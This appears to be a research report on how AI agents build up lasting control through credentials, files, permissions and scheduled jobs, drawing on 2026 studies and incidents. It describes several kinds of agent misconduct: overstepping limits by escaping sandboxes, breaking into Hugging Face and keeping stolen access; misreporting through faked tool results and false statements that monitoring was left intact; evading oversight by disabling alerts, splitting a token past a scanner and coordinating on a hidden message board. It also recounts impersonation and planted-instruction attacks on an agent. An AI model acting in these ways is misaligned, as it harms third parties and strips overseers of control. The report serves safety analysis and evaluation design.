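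Redwood Research also suggests using a copy of the model without access to the shared memory to monitor the others. Notes couldn't influence this monitor through the memory, but it might lack the background to recognize a bad action.

Rollback means reversing what a bad memory has already caused. Ding and colleagues distinguish three operations that researchers often count together:

- Restoring a stored fact or undoing a consolidation, which a system can do entirely within its own memory.
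- Compensating for a task that the agent has partly completed, for example by cancelling the steps it has taken so far.
- Reversing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment, which no change to the memory can do.

Their count of 27 works with any form of rollback covers all three, so the number that deal with outside effects is smaller still.

For any of this to work, each action needs a link to the notes that led to it. Without these links, an owner who deletes the token note would have to read the logs of every episode that loaded it to work out what the agent did because of it. Ding and colleagues found that the benchmarks they reviewed don't check for such links.

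## What control remains in the environment when an episode ends?

In the nightly-report example, the database token and the nightly job still work after someone erases the agent's context and memory. Control that survives this erasure is in the environment, mostly as credentials, files, permissions and standing processes.

| | Who can use it later | What ends it | Must the agent remember it? |
|---|---|---|---|
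| Credential | Anyone with a copy | Expiry, or revocation by the service that accepts it | Yes, or find it again; other holders can use it regardless |
| File | Anyone who can read or change it | Deletion of every copy | Not if a program loads it automatically |
| Permission | Anyone acting under the account that has it | An administrator removes it or closes the account | No |
| Standing process | Anyone who can edit its script or settings | Someone stops it and removes whatever restarts it | No |

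### Credentials

Like the database token, most credentials work for anyone who has them, because the service doesn't check who is using them. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for tying agents' credentials to particular hardware, points out that an agent's secrets can often be read by any code running alongside it and used from anywhere.

Outsiders can therefore gain an agent's access. The research organisation MITRE (2026) reports that a security researcher found hundreds of control pages for OpenClaw agents that were open to the public internet. Through these pages, the researcher could read a configuration file containing credentials for the agents' connected applications.

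An agent that has forgotten a credential has to find it again, which may not take long. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) gave agents restricted accounts on databases that also contained an administrator's name and password. The password appeared on the agent's screen in 106 of 4,032 trials, and the agent used it in 24 of those 106. Two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, accounted for all 24.

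The researchers counted these cases afterwards. Their planned test covered a single task, and no agent used the password in any of its 288 trials. But the password never appeared in those trials, so the result can't show whether an agent that saw it would have refrained from using it. In 127 of the trials, the agent guessed another account name, such as "admin", and tried to log in with it, but the database refused every attempt.

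### Files

Most files have no effect until someone opens them, but programs load some files automatically. An agent's edits to these files can affect later episodes even if the agent has no memory of making them. An agent that edits a start-up script changes what the machine does every time it starts. OpenClaw inserts an agent's instruction files into the agent's context on every turn, so an agent that edits those files changes how later episodes begin.

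Someone other than the agent or its owner may control a file. If an agent's instructions link to a document on the web, whoever can edit that document can influence the agent for as long as the link remains.

### Permissions

A permission belongs to an account. If an administrator lets the agent's account edit the payroll folder, the agent can edit it in every later episode under that account, even if it finds this out only by trying. Any other program that uses the account can edit the folder too.

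*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a catalogue of the risks of machine accounts, uses the term "orphaned AI identity" for an agent or service account that stays active after its project ends. Many companies periodically ask managers and employees to confirm that people still need their access. According to the catalogue, these reviews don't work for AI agents, so the agents' access goes unreviewed.

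### Standing processes

A standing process is the only one of the four that keeps acting without anyone using it. How hard it is to stop depends on how the agent started it. A simple background script normally stops when the machine restarts, but a scheduled job survives the restart. Killing the running program won't stop the job for good if the scheduler will launch it again.

Standing processes often depend on the other three. If the database revokes the nightly job's token, the job will still start every night but fail to log in. A script that only changes files on its own machine would keep working. Anyone who can edit the job's script can make it do something else with the same database access.

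### Two weeks with six agents

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, observed what agents left behind on real machines. They set up six OpenClaw agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran around the clock on its own virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of persistent storage. Over two weeks in February 2026, 20 AI researchers talked to the agents through email and Discord and tried to make them fail.

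The agents had daily logs, a file of long-term notes and a tool for searching both. Before compaction, OpenClaw prompted them to save anything important. They could also act without a new message from a person. A "heartbeat" triggered the agent to go through a checklist, every 30 minutes by default, and "cron jobs" ran at scheduled times. The agents could run any command on their machines, some with administrator rights.

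In one case, a researcher tried to get Ash, an agent owned by someone else, stuck in a loop. The researcher first asked Ash to keep checking for recently modified files until nothing had changed, but Ash stopped after about three minutes. The researcher then asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to watch whether that file went out of date. Ash started two background scripts that looped endlessly, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported that the setup was complete.

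When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash listed several problems, including that the scripts would be hard to stop later. But it left the two existing scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

In a later attempt, the researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to keep replying to each other's messages. Flux scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. Shapira and colleagues first reported that the conversation went on for at least nine days. In a corrected web edition, they say it lasted about an hour, after which the agents stopped their own relay jobs. They don't specify whether Flux's message-checking job was one of them, so the two scripts are the clearer example of control that outlasted its task.

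Shapira and colleagues describe these as routine requests that agents turned into permanent changes to the owner's server. That description fits the outcome, but the researchers had designed the requests to cause loops, and a request to monitor a file could reasonably call for a process that keeps running. Ash was wrong to start one with no end condition at the request of someone who didn't own the server.

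### Files that grew and a takeover

Another researcher, Natalie, asked the two Claude agents to remember all their conversations with her. Each agent created a file about her and added to it after every exchange, without telling the owner, Andy, that it was using up his storage. Andy knew because he was measuring storage for the experiment, but an owner who wasn't taking part would have had to notice the files on his own.

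Natalie then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the email server stopped working after the tenth. The attachments are a more likely cause of the failure than the growing files, although the summary of this case mentions the files and the failure together.

The paper's abstract also lists "partial system takeover" as an observed behavior, without saying which case it refers to. The closest match is a case where a person took over an agent, Ash. A researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner, Chris. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash compared user IDs and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation and accepted the name as proof. On the researcher's instructions, Ash deleted the files containing its memory, tool settings and character,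 changed its name and reassigned administrative access.

Ash's suspicion of the researcher was held in the first channel's context and did not carry over to the second channel. Ash could delete files and change its settings from either channel because those abilities came from the machine.

In a similar case, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to keep a link to it in its memory file. The document was on a website where the researcher could still edit it, and the researcher later added instructions, including a list of people to ban. Ash then removed members from the server. It refused some of the other added instructions about half the time, but eventually followed those too after the researcher reworded them.

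### Was this power-seeking?

In both takeover cases, the person gained control and the agent lost it or used it on that person's behalf. The rest of the study doesn't fit a simple account of power-seeking either, since people started most of the agents' actions. The agents could have used heartbeats and scheduled jobs to pursue long projects on their own, but rarely did so unless someone told them to. Even Ash, which had instructions to act autonomously, usually asked for detailed directions.

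Scheduled jobs often failed to run until an upgrade on February 10, which could be part of the explanation. But Shapira and colleagues report that even after the upgrade, the agents didn't use scheduling this way on their own initiative.

Agents also gave up control surprisingly easily. Ash wiped its own email setup to protect a secret that Natalie had told it, and agreed to leave the Discord server when another researcher said its presence was upsetting. The best evidence against this is that Ash refused to delete its whole memory file for the same researcher, saying it would cease to exist "as a coherent agent". But a few days later, it deleted that file and the others when the fake Chris told it to, without checking who was asking, so it probably wasn't determined to preserve itself.

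*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports a counterexample. In two runs, agents with the general objective of keeping a program running set it up to restart automatically, though nobody had asked them to.

We can't tell from this evidence how often agents leave standing processes behind. Shapira and colleagues were looking for vulnerabilities, for which one example is enough, and they say they did not aim to estimate failure rates. They also didn't record every attempt that failed. Their setup gave untrusted people direct access to the agents' channels, against OpenClaw's security advice.

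The agents' reports of what remains are also unreliable. After wiping its email setup, Ash said that the secret was gone, but Chris could still see the email in the mailbox on the provider's website.

### Two credentials a day

An agent can build up a lot of access without seeking power if it acquires credentials faster than they expire. Suppose an agent's normal work gives it two new credentials a day. If each one lasts 90 days, the agent has 60 live credentials after 30 days and 180 after 90 days. The total then levels off, because two expire each day as two new ones arrive. If each one lasts a day, the agent never has more than two.

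In general, once the total has levelled off,

live credentials = credentials gained per day × average lifetime in days

The agent does the same work in both cases and has the same interest in power. The expiry rule alone would explain a count of 180 live credentials, though an inspector who found them might suspect hoarding.

The number of working credentials also takes time to fall after the agent stops. If the owner retires the agent while it has 180 credentials, 90 of them still work 45 days later, and the last one expires after 90 days. If the credentials didn't expire, all 180 would work until someone revoked them.

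### How long do agents' credentials last?

The 90 days in the example is an assumption, and recent surveys give only indirect evidence about the real figure. Several looked at the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet. Of these, 29% relied on fixed tokens or keys, which typically work until someone replaces them. Another 30% used OAuth, which lets users log in and grant access, often through tokens that expire. Many of the remaining servers exposed their tools without any authentication.

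*Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. The two surveys disagree partly because one probed running servers and the other analyzed open-source projects. The paper also cites a survey of public GitHub code that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 (about 9%) were valid.

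The best figure for how long credentials last comes from ordinary websites. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) found 1,748 valid keys exposed on the web, and that exposed keys stayed there for 12 months on average. If an agent's credentials lasted that long, two new ones a day would add up to about 730. But nobody had chosen to keep the exposed keys public, and developers may treat keys they have given to agents differently.

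*Agents in the Wild* (2026) searched posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 572 strings that looked like API keys, from 101 agents. The search matched text patterns, so some of the strings may be expired or fake keys.

Permissions are probably managed even less carefully. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed, and a vendor's estimate that accounts in its data used just 1% of their permissions. Security vendors benefit from alarming figures, and neither number is specifically about language agents.

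None of these surveys followed agents over time to measure how long they keep their access after the task it was for ends. The stock-and-flow calculation requires that duration.

### Expiry, revocation and ownership

An owner can shorten the average lifetime of credentials by making them expire, revoking them when a task ends, or both. Suppose each task takes three days, and the agent gets the credentials for a task at the start.

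| Rule | Average lifetime | Live credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Expire after 90 days | 90 days | 180 |
| Revoke when the task ends | 3 days | 6 |
| Revoke when the task ends but miss one in ten; those expire after 90 days | 11.7 days | About 23 |
| The same, but missed ones expire after 7 days | 3.4 days | About 7 |
| Expire after 1 day | 1 day | 2 |

In the third row, the 10% of credentials that revocation misses account for 18 of the 23 still live. Revocation therefore works much better when credentials also expire fairly soon. If missed credentials never expired, they would accumulate at 73 a year.

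The one-day rule gives the lowest total but would interrupt every three-day task. Over a ten-day job, each credential needs nine renewals if it lasts one day and 239 if it lasts one hour. If each renewal has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure per credential is about 1% with one-day credentials and 21% with one-hour credentials. Hourly renewal is impractical if a person has to approve each one.

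Automatic renewal avoids the interruptions, but the agent then needs some longer-lasting authority to renew. An agent that can keep renewing a one-hour token for a year effectively has a year of access. The short expiry still limits how long a thief who copies only the token can use it. It limits the agent itself only if renewal stops when the task ends.

Someone also has to know that the task has ended. Assigned ownership gives every credential and scheduled job a named person who decides whether to renew or remove it. An administrator who finds an unfamiliar job without an owner may leave it alone for fear of breaking something. Owners have to spend time on reviews, though, and one may be on leave when a long task needs an urgent renewal. If an owner removed the agent's unexpiring credentials every 90 days, their number would climb to 180 before each review and average about 90.

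### Permissions for a single step

The tightest rule would give an agent each permission only for the step that requires it. In *CreepScope*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared this rule with looser ones in 12 simulated workflows of four to seven steps, involving storage, communication and cloud services. At each step, they counted the permissions the agent had but didn't need at that moment.

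| Rule | Unneeded permissions, added up over all steps | Permissions left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Everything available, throughout | 117.3 | 22.3 |
| Everything the task needs, from the start | 26 | 5.5 |
| Each permission when first needed, then kept | 13 | 5.5 |
| Each permission for one step only | 0 | 0 |

Granting permissions only when the agent needed them, rather than all at the start, halved the total held over the episode but left the same number at the end. Waiting to grant permissions therefore doesn't reduce what remains after the episode unless something also revokes them.

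In a small live test, an agent running Qwen2 7B sent an approved email and then received a fake delivery receipt containing an instruction to send a second email to an outsider. The second email went out in all nine runs where the agent kept its permission to send, and in none of the three where the permission had expired. The agent finished the legitimate task every time.

The single-step rule performed perfectly partly because Yu and colleagues told the system exactly what each step would need. No workflow needed the same permission twice, and none involved retries or alternative routes. The simulation is therefore little evidence of how much the rule would hinder long tasks, where an agent often has to go back to something it thought it had finished. According to *Who Governs the Machine?*, when nobody can predict what an agent will need, an organisation has to grant too many permissions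 or accept that the agent will sometimes fail.

### Acquiring less and handing it back

An owner can also reduce the number of credentials an agent gains each day. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tests a system that works out an agent's permissions from the text of each task it receives. The paper argues that nobody can misuse a credential that was never issued, however capable the agent is. This is true of credentials the system controls, but not of passwords that someone else left in a database, like the ones the agents found in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*.

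Another option is to keep credentials where the agent can use them but not read them. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes vaults that store tokens separately from the agent's code. The agent never sees the tokens, so it can't copy them into its notes. However, the survey also finds that the instructions for many development frameworks are to store keys unencrypted, in settings that the agent's program can read.

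An agent that has finished with an access token has no reason to return it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes penalizing agents for keeping access they don't use. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 units for each step an agent holds the token and 1 unit for returning it. An agent with 50 steps left and no further use for the token would be penalized 5 units for keeping it and 1 unit for returning it. But the agent could keep a copy of a token it returns, so the proposal requires something other than the agent to enforce the release. In practice, the service would have to revoke the token.

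Control gained with a credential can remain even when the credential expires on time. A one-day token may be enough to create an account, share a folder with an outsider or schedule a job, and those changes stay after the token expires. The owner therefore has to check what the agent did with a credential as well as whether the credential still works. That can be difficult if the agent was using a person's login, because services then can't distinguish the agent's actions from that person's, as *Agent Authenticator* points out.

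## What did long-running agents build up in the incidents of 2026?

The agents that Shapira and colleagues observed in February 2026 rarely pursued long projects unless a person told them to. By that summer, OpenAI was running models trained to keep going, and some of them gained access that nobody had given them.

### A model that kept trying

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI described an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction. The new model often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox, the closed environment where it was supposed to work.

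In one test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack. But the competition's instructions were to submit results on the public website GitHub, and the model followed those instead. The sandbox should have prevented this, but the model found a way out after an hour. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task.

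OpenAI quickly closed the submission its model had left on a public site, but other entrants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite it. One of these came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which built on the submission while another company was testing the model on the same competition.

An agent that keeps trying can become likely to get past a restriction even when each attempt will probably fail. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an agent that tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Persistence doesn't help if the restriction has no weakness, and every attempt gives someone a chance to notice. If each attempt also has a 1% chance of getting the agent shut down, the agent has at most about a 50% chance of getting through first, however long it runs.

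OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model to retain instructions, and added a monitor that reviews whole runs instead of single actions and can pause them. When OpenAI replayed earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be low-severity. In one of these, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and began logging in to its user's other machines without a good reason. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. It didn't publish the number of runs or failures, so we can't tell how often the model behaved this way.

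### A message board between isolated agents

The same month, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag, but some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI hasn't said whether the research model was the one it had paused.

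OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but their machines all installed software from the same server, and the agents discovered they could leave messages on it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through this server between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

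In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the habit to earlier training runs. Agents first wrote notes into shared systems, often as external memory for themselves. Other agents found the notes and realized they could collaborate there too. On May 12, for example, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking others to upload it. By the next day, more agents were finding such notes and adding their own.

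A board like this can make up for short runs because the findings posted to it last as long as the board does. Suppose a search takes 30 hours, but each agent's run lasts only 10. No agent can finish the search alone, no matter how many start it. If each agent posts its findings before it stops, and the next one spends an hour reading them, the first agent contributes 10 hours of searching and the next two contribute 9 each. The fourth then finishes the search three hours into its run.

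On July 9, the agent that had started the main board was stuck on an impossible task when a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself. The first agent posted its full notes so that the new agent could take over the research. The new agent read them and skipped an inspection that the first had already done. It then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to the new agent.

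The board also let agents keep information through resets. OpenAI's system sometimes reset an agent's machine, which returned the agent's own memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. Some agents apparently began backing up their notes there.

But agents also spread a mistake through the board. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags, which was all they needed for a perfect score. However, the ExploitGym paper had led them to believe that the scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI had not implemented that check, but agents warned newcomers about it, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool it.

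### What they accumulated and how long it lasted

The table combines the findings of Wijk and colleagues with those of OpenAI. The "software server" is the one that hosted the board.

| | What the agents had | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Findings about the scorer, working methods and dead ends | Longer than the runs of the agents that posted it; OpenAI erased one board on July 6, and agents started another on July 8 |
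| Access to the software server | Administrator rights and accounts | June 26 to July 5; regained on July 13 and again on July 19 |
| Access to Hugging Face | Users' credentials, production credentials, and the ability to run commands on 41 production workers | July 10 to July 13 |
| Files | About 5,900 files on the board, and copies of private code and data, some of them on outside services | Until someone deletes every copy; OpenAI began removing public copies on July 20 |
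| Division of labor | Coordinators, specialist groups, and rules for pausing or vetoing an action | The main coordinators' runs had all ended by early July 12; later agents reused some conventions |

The first board ended after the agents' heavy use crashed the server on July 4. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and replaced the server with a clean copy. The evaluations resumed on July 7, and the agents were exchanging messages on a second board a day later.

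The clean copy restored the environment but not the model's weights. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels, and the research model had trained while the old board existed. OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea of a new board more obvious to the agents.

On July 19, agents in a separate evaluation found key material and code that earlier agents had left in readable storage, and used it to regain administrator rights on the software server. These agents ran on a different internal model from the earlier ones, so control had passed between models through files alone. Anyone who found the key material could create new administrator credentials, so the earlier agents didn't need to leave a process running. The next day, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

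Most of the agents that had been using the access stopped before it ended. At about 1:30 a.m. UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine. Activity on the board fell sharply, but Hugging Face didn't cut off the remaining agents until the following day.

### Did longer runs cause it?

OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the board, and that agents often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they kept working. Some of the budgets were far larger than those in its public products. These findings are the most direct evidence from the incident that longer runs lead to more unauthorised activity.

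Task difficulty complicates the comparison. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. An agent can stop once it finishes a solvable task, but it may use its whole budget on an impossible one. Difficult tasks therefore make runs longer and give agents a reason to look for another way to pass. OpenAI's comparison also counts which agents joined the board but doesn't measure how much access each had at the end.

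Instructions also seem to have mattered a lot. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran the same kind of test with the harness and system prompt of its coding product, Codex, and the agents' tendency to compromise outside systems fell to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its products are safer than its research setup, and it hasn't reported how this tendency changes with run length. Still, a reduction this large would mean a long run doesn't have to end in a break-in, even when the task tempts the agent to cheat.

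### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues studied the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. They used a language model to label the motives in each agent's written reasoning, and an agent could have more than one.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
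| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The language model assigned each agent one main motive. For about 60% of agents it was to understand the scorer, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or records of other attempts. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score on their test.

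The agents mostly didn't behave as if they had open-ended ambitions for power. We would expect an agent with such ambitions to value access even when it doesn't help with the current task, to try to keep itself running, and to hide from people who could stop it. But the successor that had coordinated much of the work seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once it found no connection to the systems running its task. Several agents volunteered for experiments that ended their own runs. Agents often reasoned about evading automated checks, but very rarely about hiding from people.

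Concern for their own scores doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior either. They left thousands of notes for others, which an agent trying only to do well in its own episode would have no reason to do. Some believed they had already lost any chance of passing, so they had little to lose by helping. But agents often shared discoveries without any clear benefit to their own task, and Wijk and colleagues describe a general inclination to help "peers". OpenAI thinks the behavior grew out of training with an official collaboration tool, where cooperation was useful. If so, a habit of cooperating was enough to carry control from one run to the next, without any agent needing to plan beyond its own run.

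The 66 agents with a general interest in infrastructure or credentials are the best support here for theories of power-seeking, since such access is useful for many goals. The attack also counts as power-seeking in this report's sense, because the agents sought unauthorized control, and many of them recognized that it was unauthorized. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". In about 1,300 transcripts, three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried.

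### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. It was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the motive labels in detail, and they can't rule out that the model misled them.

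At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool results that agents had faked. All the cases the investigators found were obvious, small tests, but they may have missed subtler ones. The faking affects the findings on motive less, because these come from the agents' reasoning, which the agents showed no sign of trying to alter. But even unaltered reasoning may not show why a model acted as it did.

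OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, and virtually all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. This left out the training runs where the habit began, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the question of whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say that no redactions were important to their conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

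The investigation also had no comparison group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the main set of transcripts came from a search for those that used the board, so the data can't show how these agents differed from the many that never joined. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent working alone probably could not have, though they acknowledge this is hard to judge without further experiments. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied, so some of their coordination may have been wasted.

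### Could agents run without anyone knowing?

Two months before the attack, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) addressed whether AI companies' own agents could obtain computing power that nobody was monitoring. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored those models. METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

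METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It didn't think they could make the deployment highly robust against security and monitoring, but it expected this to change substantially within months. Agents routinely cheated on METR's hardest tasks. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* attributes the motive to training that rewards models for convincing people, by whatever means they can find, that they have solved a problem. This motive doesn't require any long-term ambition.

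The Hugging Face incident broadly fits this assessment. From July 9, the agents could run commands on a cloud machine that someone else was renting, and they used it as a base for the attack. But neither OpenAI nor the investigators report that the agents ran copies of themselves there. They still depended on the runs OpenAI had started, which is why much of the activity stopped when those runs ended.

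The agents weren't stopped earlier mainly because people didn't act on what they saw. On June 27, an alert led OpenAI's staff to an evaluation whose agents were using the software server as a message board, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI didn't find evidence linking its agents to it until four days later. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

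METR's assessment relied on the cooperation of the companies, which could withdraw without anyone finding out and could withhold private details. METR says its need for good relationships with them influenced some of its decisions, including which redactions it challenged. It tentatively plans a similar assessment for late 2026.

### Reports since October

In early October, OpenAI said it had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity involving its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). In November, California sued the company, alleging that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). These figures count different things,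 and neither comes with the total number of runs, so we can't use them to estimate how common such behavior is.

In two of the newer incidents, agents disabled monitoring. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team on October 3, treating an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to turn them off. Another agent removed a program's monitoring to match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it hadn't. OpenAI discovered that case on October 6. It suggests that this might be "benign" over-persistence but says it has no satisfying explanation. A change like this can outlast the agent's run and make other agents' later actions harder to notice.

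OpenAI disclosed four more incidents from June, three of which it had discovered only in August or September. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) reports that in one of them, a model searching for public information got into an organization's internal system and changed it. The model kept its access after someone undid the changes. It downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data and didn't report its actions to the evaluators.

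In another of the June incidents, an agent knew that it wasn't allowed to use the web but found a way to reach it through outside services. It kept developing this method after finding another way to answer, and after the task was over. This behavior is harder to explain than the Hugging Face attack as an attempt to pass a test, because the access could no longer help the agent pass. The agent may have valued the access for its own sake, or training may have taught it to persist without teaching it when to stop. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving similar agents a finished task and checking whether they keep seeking access in particular or just continue whatever they were doing before.

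## When do short evaluations miss accumulated control?

OpenAI paused its long-running model because of behavior that pre-deployment tests had missed. It has since concluded that evaluations are most useful when they reflect how a model will run in real use, including how long.

Suppose an agent finds a database token while repairing a report and, a week later, uses the token to read tables unrelated to its task. A short evaluation could miss this for four reasons.

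| Reason | What happens in the test | What would show the second Monday |
|---|---|---|
| The run stops too early | The agent takes the token, and the test ends that afternoon | A run that lasts until the following Monday |
| A reset removes what earlier runs left | The second Monday starts with a clean machine and an empty memory | Keeping the machine, the memory and the token between episodes |
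| The measure discounts distant effects | The agent takes the token and uses it, but the score hardly changes | Counting the use at full weight |
| The test contains too few long tasks | Every task is over within hours, so the agent has no occasion to return to the token | Tasks with stages that arrive days apart |

In all four cases, the evaluation misses the use of the token, but discounting leaves both events in the log, so anyone can rescore them. (At one step a minute, a discount factor of 0.99 gives an effect a week away a weight of about 10⁻⁴⁴.) In the other three cases, the agent never uses the token during the test, so reanalysis can't recover that use. An inventory at the end of the first run would at least list the token, if the evaluator takes it before the reset.

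Ding and colleagues note that developers usually build and test agents as if each episode were the only one, and discard everything when it ends. Ding and colleagues want persistent agents to satisfy certain guarantees, for example that deleting a record also removes whatever the agent derived from it. An agent that starts afresh every episode satisfies these guarantees automatically, so its perfect score is no evidence about an agent that keeps its state.

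Among 1,547 papers, Chen and colleagues found fewer than a dozen with tests of what carries over from one task to the next. One of these, SWE-Bench-CL, arranges software repairs from the same project in chronological order. These benchmarks measure whether agents learn, but an evaluator could use the same task sequences to record what an agent controls after each task.

A test can also be too short because it evaluates one action at a time. When a scanner blocked OpenAI's model from sending an authentication token, the model split the token into two fragments and rejoined them while its program ran. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own.

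### When the test ends before the event

Statisticians call an observation censored when it ends before the event of interest happens. If an agent runs for eight hours without taking an unauthorized credential, we know only that it needs more than eight hours to take one, if it ever does.

Suppose an agent has a constant 0.1% chance per hour of taking such a credential. The chance that it has done so after t hours is 1 − 0.999ᵗ.

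| Hours of running | Chance that the agent has taken a credential |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

This agent would almost never take a credential during an eight-hour test, but it would probably take one if it ran for six weeks. Even if the eight-hour test were repeated 100 times, there would be a 45% chance that the agent never took a credential in any of them.

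Running more tests of the same length helps if the rate is constant, but not if the agent first has to prepare for longer than a test lasts. Suppose it needs 20 hours to explore the network and only then has a 0.1% chance per hour of showing the behavior. An evaluator with 800 hours of test time would have no chance of seeing the behavior in 100 eight-hour runs, but a 47% chance of seeing it at least once in eight 100-hour runs.

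The calculation has to include runs in which nothing happened. If an agent takes a credential in only one of 100 eight-hour runs, three hours in, the estimated rate is one event in 795 hours (99 full runs plus three hours). Averaging only over runs with an event would misleadingly suggest that agents take a credential after three hours.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) reports a "resilience" score that can mislead when read alone. The benchmark puts agents under pressure that rises through 12 levels and records when they first use a forbidden tool. The score is the average level at which this happens, counting only the scenarios where it does. Within one subject area, a model that gave in at level 6 in every scenario would score 6, which is better than the 1 scored by a model that gave in at level 1 in just one scenario out of 100. The researchers intend the score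 to describe how a model fails once it does, and they report the share of failures separately, so a reader needs both numbers.

### What a hundred clean runs can establish

Suppose an evaluator sees no events in 100 runs of eight hours. To find an upper bound on the hourly rate r, we ask how high r could be before such a clean result became unlikely, with 5% as the usual cutoff. The chance of 800 hours without an event is about e^(−800r), which equals 5% when

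r ≈ 3 / 800 = 0.375% per hour

The evaluator can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 0.375% an hour. But the clean result doesn't rule out an agent with a rate close to that limit, and at 0.375% an hour, the chance of taking at least one credential in 500 hours, or about three weeks, is 1 − e^(−0.00375 × 500), or about 85%.

Even the 85% depends on a constant rate. Here is what the same 100 clean runs allow under different assumptions.

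| Assumption about the agent | Highest 500-hour risk that fits the clean runs |
|---|---|
| It takes a credential in the first eight hours or never | About 3% |
| It has the same chance in every hour | About 85% |
| It needs 20 hours of preparation first | 100% |

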